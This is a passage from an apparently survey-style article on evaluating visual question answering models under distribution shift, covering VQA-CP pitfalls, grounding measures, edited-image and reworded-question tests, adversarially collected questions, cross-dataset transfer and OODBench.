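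Researchers who select models on the test set can exploit the inversion unintentionally. If random guesses beat a trained network, the network may score best early in training, before it has learned much. A researcher who stops training at the highest test score will keep that early version. Teney and colleagues found that the stopping point and other settings had a very large effect on scores for yes/no and number questions.

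### How retraining hides the damage

The random-image penalty resembles the published methods more closely. Each training question appears a second time with an image taken from another question, and the method lowers the probability of the correct answer in that case, because the picture gives no support for it. The network minimises

loss = error with the right image + λ × P(correct answer | question, random image)

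Answer probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the usual answer raises the others. With λ = 12, the VQA-CP score rises from 38.82% to 55.37%, while in-distribution accuracy drops by 10.5 points.

The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have missed most of that drop. When Teney and colleagues did this, plain UpDn scored 59.93% and the version with the penalty scored 57.24%, a difference of 2.7 points. Because of VQA v2's paired images, "yes" and "no" are about equally common answers, so a method that works by inverting frequencies has little to invert and does little harm.

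Some of the published gains seem real. Teney and colleagues trained several methods on the "other" questions alone, where guessing hardly helps. Gradient supervision, which trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised the shifted score from 43.33% to 44.70% and the in-distribution (ID) score from 54.74% to 56.10%. Unshuffling raised the shifted score by 4.73 points and lowered the ID score by 0.76. The random-image penalty seems more to trade one score for the other, since at its best setting it raised the shifted score by 1.99 points and lowered the ID score by 2.25.

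### Teaching a model where to look

HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019, are meant to make a model use the right part of the image. They calculate how strongly an answer's score responds to changes in each image region, then train the model to respond most to the regions people consider relevant. Both raised UpDn's VQA-CP score by eight to nine points.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately bad guidance. HINT reached 48.2% with human guidance, 48.0% with guidance that pointed to irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random guidance. SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% in every case. Changing the random guidance with each pass through the data made no difference. The versions with good and bad guidance were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

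All the versions did worse on the training data. UpDn's training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget the training priors. To test this, they dropped the guidance and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the shifted test.

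Human guidance improved grounding somewhat compared with random guidance, but it did not improve accuracy. Even with human guidance, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant image regions.

Teney and colleagues point out another possible leak. The human annotations cover only some of the training questions, and the answers in that subset happen to resemble the test answers more closely. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the penalty towards zero still gave 48.2% when Shrestha and colleagues applied it to the entire training set.

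### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

If a method makes a model rely less on priors, it should also help on VQA-CE and GQA-OOD, where the training data keep their ordinary frequencies. Dancette and colleagues tested seven methods on VQA-CE, all built on UpDn. The table gives a selection.

| Method added to UpDn | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-CE easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
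| None | 39.74 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 32.25 | 75.03 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 34.26 | 73.12 |
| LMH+CSS | 58.95 | 34.36 | 62.08 |
| Random-image penalty | 55.37 | 34.41 | 76.21 |
| LfF | 39.49 | 34.27 | 76.60 |

LMH+CSS has the highest VQA-CP score, 19 points above plain UpDn. But it gains only 0.45 points over UpDn on the VQA-CE counterexamples and loses 14.61 on the easy questions. None of the seven methods gains more than 0.50 points on the counterexamples, and three lose points. LfF, which was not designed for VQA-CP, gains about as much as LMH+CSS on the counterexamples and loses almost nothing on the easy questions.

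VQA-CE includes shortcuts that combine words with objects, and methods aimed at question types may not address those. GQA-OOD is a fairer test for these methods in this respect because it concerns priors tied to the question, which they target.

Kervadec and colleagues tested three methods on it. In the one they call LM, a separate component supplies the training frequency b(a) of each answer for the type of question. During training, LM combines this with the network's own prediction f(a):

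combined prediction ∝ f(a) × b(a)^g

where the network sets the weight g for each question. If the frequencies already favour the right answer, the network has little left to learn from that example. At test time the frequencies drop out and only f remains. BP is a simpler version without the adjustable weight. RUBi instead trains a branch that receives only the question, then removes it for the test.

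All three methods made UpDn worse on the rare answers they should have helped with. Its tail accuracy fell from 42.1% to 35.7% with RUBi, 32.2% with LM (33% in the paper's text) and 30.8% with BP. LM has the highest VQA-CP score in the comparison, 52.0%, but one of the lowest tail scores. That 52.0% appears to be for LMH, which adds a further penalty to LM. Kervadec and colleagues left the penalty out on GQA because the results were better without it, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Teney and colleagues list 48.78% on VQA-CP for LM without the penalty, still far above plain UpDn.

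The methods reduced the gap between frequent and rare answers mainly by lowering accuracy on the frequent ones. With LM, head accuracy fell from 49.1% to 35.9%. When Kervadec and colleagues left RUBi's question-only branch in place during the test, tail accuracy went back up to 42.1%, the same as for plain UpDn, so keeping a model from learning common patterns evidently doesn't teach it to handle rare ones.

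### VQA-VS and the choice of validation data

Si and colleagues designed VQA-VS in 2022 partly to rule out the three practices. They used 70% of the questions for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing, and drew the nine shifted test sets from the test questions. The same trained model therefore gets an ID score and nine OOD scores, the training answers keep their natural frequencies, and researchers must use the ID validation questions to choose between models.

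| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, ID | VQA-VS, mean of nine shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 65.20 | 46.80 |
| UpDn + LMH | 52.01 | 56.89 | 45.85 |
| UpDn + SSL | 57.59 | 64.81 | 45.62 |
| UpDn + LPF, weak | 52.07 | 62.73 | 45.03 |
| UpDn + LPF, strong | 55.67 | 54.72 | 43.31 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 72.21 | 53.70 |

Every method that improved UpDn on VQA-CP lowered its average on VQA-VS. LPF shows this most clearly because it has a setting for how strongly it discourages learning from frequent answers. The stronger setting scores higher on VQA-CP and lower on both VQA-VS measures. LXMERT, which was pretrained on images and text, scores lower on VQA-CP than every UpDn variant with an added method, but higher than all of them on each of the nine shifted sets in VQA-VS.

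LMH improved accuracy slightly on the set that targets question types, from 32.43% to 33.36%, but lost about a point on the set that targets keywords. So it has some of the intended effect, but a narrow one. Si and colleagues ran each method from its released code, and tuning the settings for the new data might have improved the results a little.

They also measured how much the choice of validation data matters. The scores below are averages over the nine shifted sets.

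| Data used to select the model | UpDn | UpDn + SSL | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shifted test questions | 47.08 | 47.32 | 53.97 |
| Other questions with the same shifts | 46.96 | 47.22 | 53.88 |
| ID questions | 46.80 | 45.62 | 53.88 |

SSL trains on mismatched images and questions to balance the data. Whether it beats plain UpDn depends on the selection rule. SSL scores about a quarter of a point higher if the researcher selects on shifted data, and 1.18 points lower otherwise.

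Researchers who study OOD generalisation outside VQA have more experience with this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) distinguish three ways to validate a model when data come from several sources: on held-back data from the training sources, on each training source in turn while leaving it out of training, or on data from the test source. They call the last an "oracle" and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. *OoD-Bench* (2021) compromises by using validation data that follow neither the training nor the test distribution, which assumes that a model that copes with one shift will also cope with another.

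ID validation is the safest way to keep test information from leaking into model selection, but it may not pick the best model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adopts it for fairness and concedes that ID accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data. For VQA, one could select a model on one kind of shift and test it on another. The nine sets of VQA-VS would allow this in principle, but some of them share many questions, so test information could still leak.

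### Do correct answers depend on the relevant part of the image?

A model could also do well on a shifted test without visual grounding, which means basing its answers on the relevant parts of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined four OOD splits for this problem. They argue that on an ideal OOD test, a model should answer correctly only if both its reasoning and its visual grounding are correct.

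To measure grounding, they used a procedure that Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. The model answers each question three times: with all the detected objects as input, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. Grounding counts as good if the answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. For a question about the colour of a cat, a well-grounded model answers "black" from the whole scene and from the cat alone, but something else from the sofa and the lamp.

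The four splits were VQA-CP v2, GQA-OOD, GQA-CP-large and VQA-HAT-CP. GQA-CP-large applies VQA-CP's re-sorting idea to GQA, and VQA-HAT-CP applies it to a small set of VQA questions with human attention maps. The last two columns give the share of all questions that a model answered correctly but with poor grounding.

| Split | Model | OOD accuracy | Correct but poorly grounded, ID | Correct but poorly grounded, OOD |
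|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | UpDn | 44.60 | 45.89 | 29.66 |
| GQA-CP-large | LXMERT | 53.51 | 49.89 | 36.22 |
| GQA-OOD | UpDn | 43.72 | 42.23 | 27.90 |
| GQA-OOD | LXMERT | 47.09 | 44.23 | 31.03 |
| VQA-CP v2 | UpDn | 41.53 | – | 36.15 |
| VQA-CP v2 | LXMERT | 42.24 | – | 39.81 |
| VQA-HAT-CP | UpDn | 40.80 | 46.52 | 33.94 |

Correct but poorly grounded answers are less common on the shifted questions than on the ID questions. They still make up 28–40% of all answers on the shifted tests, and roughly 64–78% of the correct ones.

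These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. On a yes/no question, a model that loses the relevant objects and has to guess will repeat its original answer about half the time, and the procedure then counts the grounding as poor. On open questions alone, where this should happen much less, Reich and Schultz still find that about 51–68% of correct answers are poorly grounded. For the splits made from VQA data, the grounding analysis also accepts any answer that at least one of the ten annotators gave. The LXMERT in this study is also much smaller than the original.

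Reich and Schultz then built a stricter test, GQA-AUG. They took GQA questions whose answer is an object's name and kept the wording fixed, but changed how the model's input describes that object. If the answer was "cat", the new versions replace the cat with a dog, a bird or another animal. This turned about 16,000 questions into 156,000.

UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.09% on the original questions to 16.27% on the altered ones, and LXMERT's fell from 41.95% to 13.79%. The altered questions are not harder in themselves, since the accuracy of VLR, which looks up answers by fixed rules, rose from 39.08% to 81.23%. VLR improved because the altered descriptions always support the correct answer, while the originals contain detection errors. Models gave correct answers with poor grounding on only 4–6% of the altered questions, so the test comes much closer to requiring them to use the relevant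 object.

Scores on the altered questions rose a great deal when Reich and Schultz corrected the training descriptions so that the objects relevant to each question always appeared accurately. UpDn reached 64.36% and LXMERT 58.66%, with no change to the frequencies of the training answers. This fits Kervadec and colleagues' finding that a model with "perfect sight" hardly depends on how common an answer is. However, GQA-AUG changes descriptions made of word vectors, not pixels, so it can't test a model that takes the image itself as input.

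### The same problem in newer models

Language priors still matter for recent vision-language models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) studies five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families and finds that a stronger language prior is associated with fewer correct completions. Researchers now often try to correct this when the model produces its answer, without retraining it.

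One popular approach, contrastive decoding, runs the model a second time on a damaged input, such as a noisy image. The scores from the damaged run should mostly reflect the prior, so the method subtracts them:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × damaged score

Researchers often test contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Half of the correct answers are "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows that visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy on one part of POPE from 87.1% to 88.6% but lowered it on another from 80.9% to 78.0%. In both cases it made the model say "yes" more often, which helped on the first part, where the model had said "yes" only 39.2% of the time, and hurt on the second, where it had already said "yes" 54.0% of the time.

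Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the correction used in contrastive decoding with random noise of similar size when models wrote image captions. Benchmark scores stayed the same or improved, although the noise contains no information about the image. Most of the reported captioning gains came from another part of the method, which excludes unlikely words.

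One test on POPE measured whether visual contrastive decoding pushes false "yes" answers down more than true ones. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a 2023 model, it pushed the false "yes" down more in 52.3% of random pairs of one false and one true "yes", about the same as chance. As with VQA-CP, a change in how often the model gives each answer can look like better use of the image.

### Safeguards

Some work still follows the old practice. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, from 2025, tests a new method on both versions of VQA-CP and checks ordinary performance on VQA v1 and v2. Si and colleagues explain that checking ordinary performance this way requires retraining, because the VQA-CP training set contains questions from the VQA v2 validation set.

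The studies above suggest several precautions:

- Test one trained model on both ID and shifted questions. For VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommend holding back 8,000 random training questions for this.
- Decide how to select the model before looking at the test scores, and state the rule. ID validation data are the safest choice.
- Report yes/no, number and other questions separately. Teney and colleagues would base conclusions about VQA-CP on the other questions alone.
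- Compare the method with a control that can't work for the claimed reason, such as inverted guessing, random image guidance or random noise. If the control does as well, the gain has a different cause.
- Report training accuracy too, as Shrestha and colleagues advise. A model that has learned to use the image should not have to get much worse on its training data to do well on the test.
- Vary the strength of the method, tune the baseline with equal care and repeat small comparisons with several random seeds.
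- Use tests with several kinds of shift, and report each result as well as any overall score.
- If the claim is that the model uses the right part of the image, measure that directly, for example by removing the relevant objects and checking whether the answer changes.

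## Do answers survive edited images, reworded questions and new datasets?

VQA-CP, GQA-OOD and VQA-CE all depend on which answers are common and which are rare. Other tests change the picture, the wording of the question, the way people write the questions, or the whole dataset. FRAMES-VQA combines seven test sets of this kind: IV-VQA, CV-VQA, VQA-Rephrasings, AdVQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA. In the original studies, from 2018 to 2022, models often failed after such changes. Those models are far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. Why they failed still helps in interpreting newer results, because only some of the failures involve shortcuts.

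### Removing objects from the picture

If a question asks about the colour of a surfboard, removing the surfer should not change the answer. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, built IV-VQA ("invariant VQA") on this idea. They used VQA v2, whose photographs come from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined every object from 80 categories. Their program works as follows:

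1. Keep only questions to which all ten annotators gave the same answer.
2. List the kinds of object in the picture and cross out any that the question or answer mentions. A table of synonyms helps, so "lady" and "biker" both count as "person".
3. Pick a remaining kind whose largest example covers less than 10% of the picture and barely overlaps the objects mentioned.
4. Erase all objects of that kind and let a generative network fill the gaps.

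The image editing produced about 377,000 examples, 108,239 of them for testing. A model "flips" if its answer changes between the original image and the edited one, whether or not either answer is correct.

CV-VQA ("covariant VQA") instead removes one of the objects the question asks the model to count. If a picture shows three giraffes and one is removed, the answer should fall from 3 to 2. A model's answer counts as flipped if it is not exactly one less than its answer for the original image. CV-VQA has 12,696 edited examples, 3,743 of them for testing.

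| Model | IV-VQA, accuracy on originals | IV-VQA, flipped | CV-VQA, accuracy on originals | CV-VQA, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.21 | 17.89 | 39.38 | 81.41 |
| SAAA | 70.26 | 7.85 | 49.90 | 78.44 |
| SNMN | 66.04 | 6.52 | 47.95 | 78.92 |

CNN+LSTM is a simple network, SAAA uses attention like SAN, and SNMN assembles modules like NMN. On IV-VQA, SNMN changes its answer less often than SAAA, although SNMN is less accurate.

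Some flips on IV-VQA corrected a mistake. In one picture, removing a pink umbrella led the models to name the right colour for a balloon. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such corrections show that the models relied on the removed object. They calculate that if the edit had changed the prediction at random to one of 3,000 possible answers, a wrong answer would become right in about 0.01% of cases. The rate for CNN+LSTM was 6.93%. This comparison overstates the case, because a model seldom chooses among all 3,000 answers. On a yes/no question, for example, a model that changes a wrong answer will usually give the right one.

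The editing itself could also cause flips. Three people checked 4,960 edited examples on which at least one model had flipped, and for 91% of them all three agreed that the original answer still held. But the edits may leave traces that people don't notice and that still disturb a network. Erasing and refilling a patch of empty background would be a useful control. Flips were only slightly more common for large objects than for small ones, which is some evidence against this explanation, since larger repairs should leave larger traces.

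Another problem is that the program treats every unmentioned object as irrelevant. When it erased the ball from a soccer field, all three models changed their answer to "tennis". The players and the field still indicated soccer, but a ball is reasonable evidence about a sport.

The CV-VQA flip rates include pictures that the models had already counted wrong, although Agarwal and colleagues read the results as failures on over 75% of pictures that the models had first counted correctly. SAAA's answers went from right to wrong on 31.66% of pairs, went from wrong to right on 25.38%, and were wrong both times on 21.40%. They can have been right both times on at most 22% of pairs, so the test mainly shows that these models could not count.

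A model that ignored the picture would never flip on IV-VQA, because its answer could not change when the image was edited. It would always flip on CV-VQA, where an unchanged answer counts as a flip. A low flip rate on IV-VQA is therefore a good sign only if the model also responds to edits that should change the answer. Fine-tuning SAAA on edited examples of both kinds reduced its CV-VQA flip rate from 77.74% to 52.71%, with almost no change in accuracy.

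### Asking the same question in four wordings

In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) reworded questions while keeping the images the same. They took 40,504 questions from the VQA v2 validation set, one per image. Workers saw each question with its correct answer and wrote three new versions with the same meaning. Other workers then rejected versions that changed the meaning or were ungrammatical. The resulting dataset, VQA-Rephrasings, has 162,016 questions, including the originals.

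Its consensus score, CS(k), is the share of all possible sets of k wordings in which the model answers every wording correctly. If a question has n wordings and the model gets m of them right, then

CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An answer counts as correct if it matches at least one annotator's answer. The final score is the average over all groups of wordings.

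Suppose the wordings are "Is it safe to turn left?", "Can one safely turn left?", "Is turning left safe here?" and "Would a left turn be safe?". The correct answer is "yes", but the model answers "no" only to the second wording.

- CS(1) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- CS(2) = 3/6 = 0.5, because three of the six pairs leave out the second wording.
- CS(3) = 1/4 = 0.25.
- CS(4) = 0.

A model that said "no" all four times would be perfectly consistent but score zero throughout, so the measure combines consistency with accuracy.

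MUTAN, a 2017 model, had an average CS(1) of 56.68% and a CS(4) of 32.76%. Its CS(4) would have been 56.68% if it had got each group of wordings either entirely right or entirely wrong, and about 10% if each wording had been an independent draw with the same chance of success. BAN, the strongest model in the study, reached a CS(4) of 39.87%.

MUTAN's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 59.08% on the original questions to 46.87% on the new wordings. The model may have relied on familiar phrases as shortcuts, or it may never have learned some of the new expressions.

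Rewording also leaves many shortcuts intact. A rule that links "banana" to "yellow" works for any wording that contains "banana". Shah and colleagues' training method, in which a model also learns to generate questions from answers, mainly improved BAN's consistency. It raised the model's CS(4) to 48.18%, but its accuracy on the new wordings rose only from 55.87% to 56.59%.

### Questions written to defeat a model

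*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdVQA, a dataset of questions that a model answered wrongly. Workers saw a COCO image, typed a question and received an answer from MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. They continued until the model made a mistake or they had tried at least ten questions. Other workers confirmed that the answer was wrong and that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. Ten more workers then supplied reference answers. Of the 75,669 questions tried, 28,522 were confirmed failures and became the dataset. For one of them, "What brand is the tv?", the correct answer is "lg", but three other models answered "sony" or "samsung".

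| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| Most common answer for each answer type | – | 27.39 |
| BERT, without the image | 39.47 | 26.90 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy the workers faced | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| UNITER, large version | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| M4C | 67.66 | 33.52 |

The two copies of MoViE+MCAN have the same design and differ in their random starting point, yet they score 16 points apart on AdVQA. This follows from how the questions were chosen. Imagine two equally good models, A and B, that each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, including 20 that they both get wrong. A test made of A's 30 errors gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 33%, although neither is better. The score of the model that the workers faced therefore can't be compared with any other. (Part of the gap may have a different cause,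 since Sheng and colleagues used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every other model.)

Models that resemble the one a test set was designed to defeat are also at a disadvantage. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) worked with text-only tasks and used 18 language models in turn to filter out questions that were easy for each one. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model was the filter.

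Their evidence on questions written by people supports the same conclusion but is more limited, because it comes from only two datasets. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on questions written to fool it, while most other models scored close to chance. Filtering also tended to select questions on which annotators disagreed. AdVQA seems to have avoided that problem, since at least three annotators agreed on an answer for 97.7% of its validation questions, compared with 93.4% in VQA v2.

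Workers also looked for skills that the model lacked. Number questions make up 12% of VQA v2 and 42% of the AdVQA test set, while the share of yes/no questions falls from 38% to 18%. About 15% of AdVQA's validation questions can be answered by copying text from the image. M4C, the only model in the table that can read such text, comes first on AdVQA, although four of the other models beat it on VQA v2. Its lead would probably have been smaller if the workers had been trying to fool a model that could read text.

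### Reading, blurred photographs and outside knowledge

TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA differ from VQA v2 in several ways at once, and each calls for something that VQA v2 seldom requires.

Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, built TextVQA from photographs of things like billboards and traffic signs. Its 45,336 questions on 28,408 images all require reading, such as "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?" People score 85.01% on the validation set. Pythia, which scored 68.71% on VQA v2, scored only 13.04% on TextVQA. It had been trained on TextVQA, so this was not an out-of-distribution result. Adding a text reader and a way to copy words from the image raised its score to 26.56%. Pythia had lacked the ability to read, which reducing its reliance on priors would not have fixed.

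*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people who photographed something with their phone and asked about it aloud, such as "What type of soup is this?" After private material was removed, the dataset had 31,173 questions, each answered by ten crowd workers. The people asking could not check their pictures, so many of the photos are blurred, dark or miss the object altogether. About 28% of the questions cannot be answered from the image. The correct response to these is "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", which a model trained on VQA v2 has had little reason to learn.

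*OK-VQA* (2019) introduced questions that can't be answered from the image and wording alone. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example "Why are people wearing helmets?", which requires some knowledge of cycling safety. According to the survey *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024), OK-VQA has 14,055 questions on 14,031 images, and its makers deleted questions whose answers occurred more than five times, to limit guessing. Huang and colleagues class OK-VQA as far OOD, but its photographs come from COCO, like those of VQA v2, so the shift is mainly in the knowledge required.

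### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested how well models handle a change of dataset in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*. They fine-tuned two models pretrained on captioned images, ViLBERT and ALBEF, separately on each of four datasets (VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz), then tested every version on all four. Visual Genome's questions are about photographs or parts of them. None are yes/no questions, and each has a single reference answer.

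The table shows the accuracy of an ALBEF model that writes its answers freely. Rows are test sets and columns are training sets.

| Tested on | Trained on VQA v2 | Trained on GQA | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | **72.09** | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | **64.24** | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | **44.55** | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | **47.14** |

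Scores are best compared within a row, where the test questions are the same. Training on the matching dataset always gives the best result. VQA v2 is the best substitute for each of the other three, though scores drop by 5 points on Visual Genome, 14 on GQA and 27 on VizWiz. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that VQA v2 is the most varied of the four. Its advantage isn't simply due to size, since Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions.

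They also compared generative models, which compose an answer word by word, with classification models, which choose from a fixed list of common training answers. The generative version of ALBEF usually lost less when the dataset changed. Similarly, from VQA v2 to VQA-CP, the generative version fell 22.5 points and the classification version fell 25.1. Without pretraining on images and captions, the generative version fell more (24.8 points versus 23.9), so writing answers freely did not help by itself.

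Pretraining on captioned images helped in nearly all the tests on new datasets, but least on VizWiz. Increasing the number of images from 4 million to 14 million added a median of only 0.6 points for the generative version of ALBEF and 0.1 for the classification version.

### Why accuracy falls on a new dataset

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn to solve a particular benchmark. The matrix alone can't establish that, because a missing skill, a missing answer, different annotation habits or a shortcut can each cause the same drop.

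Models lose accuracy on a new dataset partly because its questions require different skills. Many GQA questions combine several conditions, as in "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?", while VQA v2 has simpler ones like "Is the TV turned on?" On GQA questions with the answer "no", ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 was 24% less accurate than ViLBERT trained on GQA. If a model still does badly after training on the new dataset, as Pythia did on TextVQA, the change of dataset is not the main problem.

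Missing answers matter most for classification models, which can never give an answer outside their list. A model trained on VQA v2 that correctly answered every question whose answer was on its list would score only 43.6% on VizWiz and 65.1% on Visual Genome. But the classification models always scored at least 21.5 points below such ceilings, so missing answers don't fully explain their low scores.

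Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions whose answers are common in both training sets. The table gives the difference, in points, between generative ALBEF trained on the test's own dataset and the same model trained on a different one.

| Tested on | Trained elsewhere, on | Gap, all questions | Gap, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | GQA | 21.76 | 15.10 |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 14.14 | 14.09 |
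| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 5.35 | 5.38 |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 27.33 | 23.89 |

Most of the gap remains in every row. Today's vision-language models write free text, so a fixed list of answers no longer limits their scores.

The effect of annotation habits is harder to see in the scores. In Visual Genome, the reference answer to a "where" question may be "on table", so a model that answers "table" gets no credit. To measure this effect, Agrawal and colleagues showed people the image, the question and ViLBERT's answer for 10,000 questions each from VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome, and 1,440 answerable questions from VizWiz. Five people judged each answer, and it counted as correct if at least four accepted it.

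Accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points when people marked the answers instead of exact matching. The increase was larger for generative models, whose answers vary more. On most datasets it was also larger for models trained on a different dataset, which had not learned the test dataset's answer style. The classification version of ViLBERT usually beat the generative one under exact matching, but the generative version was ahead on all four datasets under human marking. Human marking narrowed the gap between familiar and new datasets but did not close it. The wording of an answer still affects how it is marked in 2026 benchmarks.

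Human marking has limits too. The judges split three to two on 32% of the questions, often because the question was vague or badly phrased, and the four-vote rule counts all of these answers as wrong. In a few cases human marking gave lower scores than exact matching because the reference answers were doubtful.

Models can carry a habit from one dataset to another. ViLBERT models trained on VizWiz answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35% of VQA v2 questions and 65% of Visual Genome questions, even though nearly all of these questions have an answer. Declining to answer is sensible on VizWiz, but the models had also learned how often to decline.

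Shortcuts account for some of the remaining errors. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" when the answer in Visual Genome was "1". The version trained on Visual Genome sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what protective gear a skateboarder was wearing, although the skateboarder wore none. These examples are convincing, but they don't show how common the problem is.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall more for answers that were rarer in the other training set, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.55 for generative ALBEF. This is weak evidence of guessing, because a model also has fewer examples from which to learn what a rare answer looks like. Part of the correlation comes from the calculation, which multiplied each fall by the number of test questions with that answer. That number tends to be high for answers that are common in the matching training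 set.

### Which tests isolate shortcuts and which measure breadth?

Paired questions come closest to isolating a shortcut, because each original serves as a control for its altered version.

| Test | Correct response | What a failure most directly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| IV-VQA | The same answer after the edit | Reliance on an unmentioned object, or on traces of the edit |
| CV-VQA | One less than before | Weak counting, or an answer that ignores the image |
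| VQA-Rephrasings | The correct answer to all four wordings | Reliance on particular phrases, or unfamiliar language |
| AdVQA | The annotators' answer | A weakness shared with the model that the workers faced |
| TextVQA | An answer based on text in the image | Weak reading |
| VizWiz | An answer, or "unanswerable" | Trouble with poor photographs, or with declining to answer |
| OK-VQA | An answer based on outside knowledge | Missing knowledge |

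Of these tests, IV-VQA isolates shortcuts best, provided that the removed object is irrelevant to the question. It detects only shortcuts that use objects in the image, so it misses language priors. CV-VQA can reveal a language prior, but only in a model that can count, so the useful measure is how often the model fails on the edited image after counting correctly in the original. VQA-Rephrasings isolates sensitivity to wording, which may or may not come from a shortcut.

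AdVQA, TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA mainly measure breadth of skill, which is often what users need to know. A blind person with a blurred photo of a soup tin cares little whether the model failed because it relied on a prior or because it couldn't read the label. But a low score on these datasets is poor evidence that a model uses shortcuts, and a high score doesn't rule it out.

Singla and colleagues' 2026 results showed that the same caution applies to newer models. Finding shortcuts in a broad test requires looking at the wrong answers, as Ma, Zhuang and colleagues did with models' default answers.

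## What counts as out of distribution for a model trained on much of the web?

VQA-CP and similar benchmarks define "out of distribution" relative to a training set whose contents anyone can inspect and count. A current vision-language model learns from an enormous collection of images and text that its developer rarely publishes. Without that collection, outsiders can't check whether a test question is unusual for the model or whether the model has already seen it.

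*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two traditional definitions of distribution shift are hard to apply to models trained on the web. In a semantic shift, the test contains categories that were absent from training, so P_train(y) = 0 for every test label y. In a covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the images change, so P_train(x) differs from P_test(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Establishing a semantic shift requires a complete list of the categories in the training data, and no such list exists for these models. Looking for rarer objects doesn't help much, because nobody can confirm that they were absent from training. Establishing a covariate shift requires P_train(x), which is also unavailable.

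Newer tests therefore use something observable in place of the training data. OODBench uses the scores of other models, SpuriVerse uses mistakes on earlier benchmarks, and tests with counterfactual images use common knowledge about what things look like.

### Objects that fit their scene poorly: OODBench

OODBench (unrelated to the similarly named OoD-Bench of 2021) treats an object in a picture as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or has an abnormal form, such as a skateboard made of cake. Lin and colleagues reason that models learn mostly about main subjects in their usual form.

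To find such objects, they use CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that score how well a text matches an image. They justify this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which VQA-VS used to find the words most closely tied to an answer. Here it measures how closely an image x and a caption c are tied.

A perfectly trained matching model would produce the score

f(x, c) = τ × PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. Ranking several captions for one image by their scores then gives the same order as ranking them by PMI. But this PMI describes the data that CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from, so a low score shows at most that the pairing is unusual for those two models.

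The selection works as follows:

1. Take photographs in which people have already labelled the objects. COCO and LVIS supply everyday scenes, and nuScenes and Cityscapes supply street scenes for autonomous driving.
2. Let each matching model score the category names against the image.
3. Flag a labelled object if its score is below 0.05, or if another category scores higher.
4. Put the object in the easier set, OOD-S, if only one of the two models flags it, and in the harder set, OOD-H, if both do. People then check a sample of the results.

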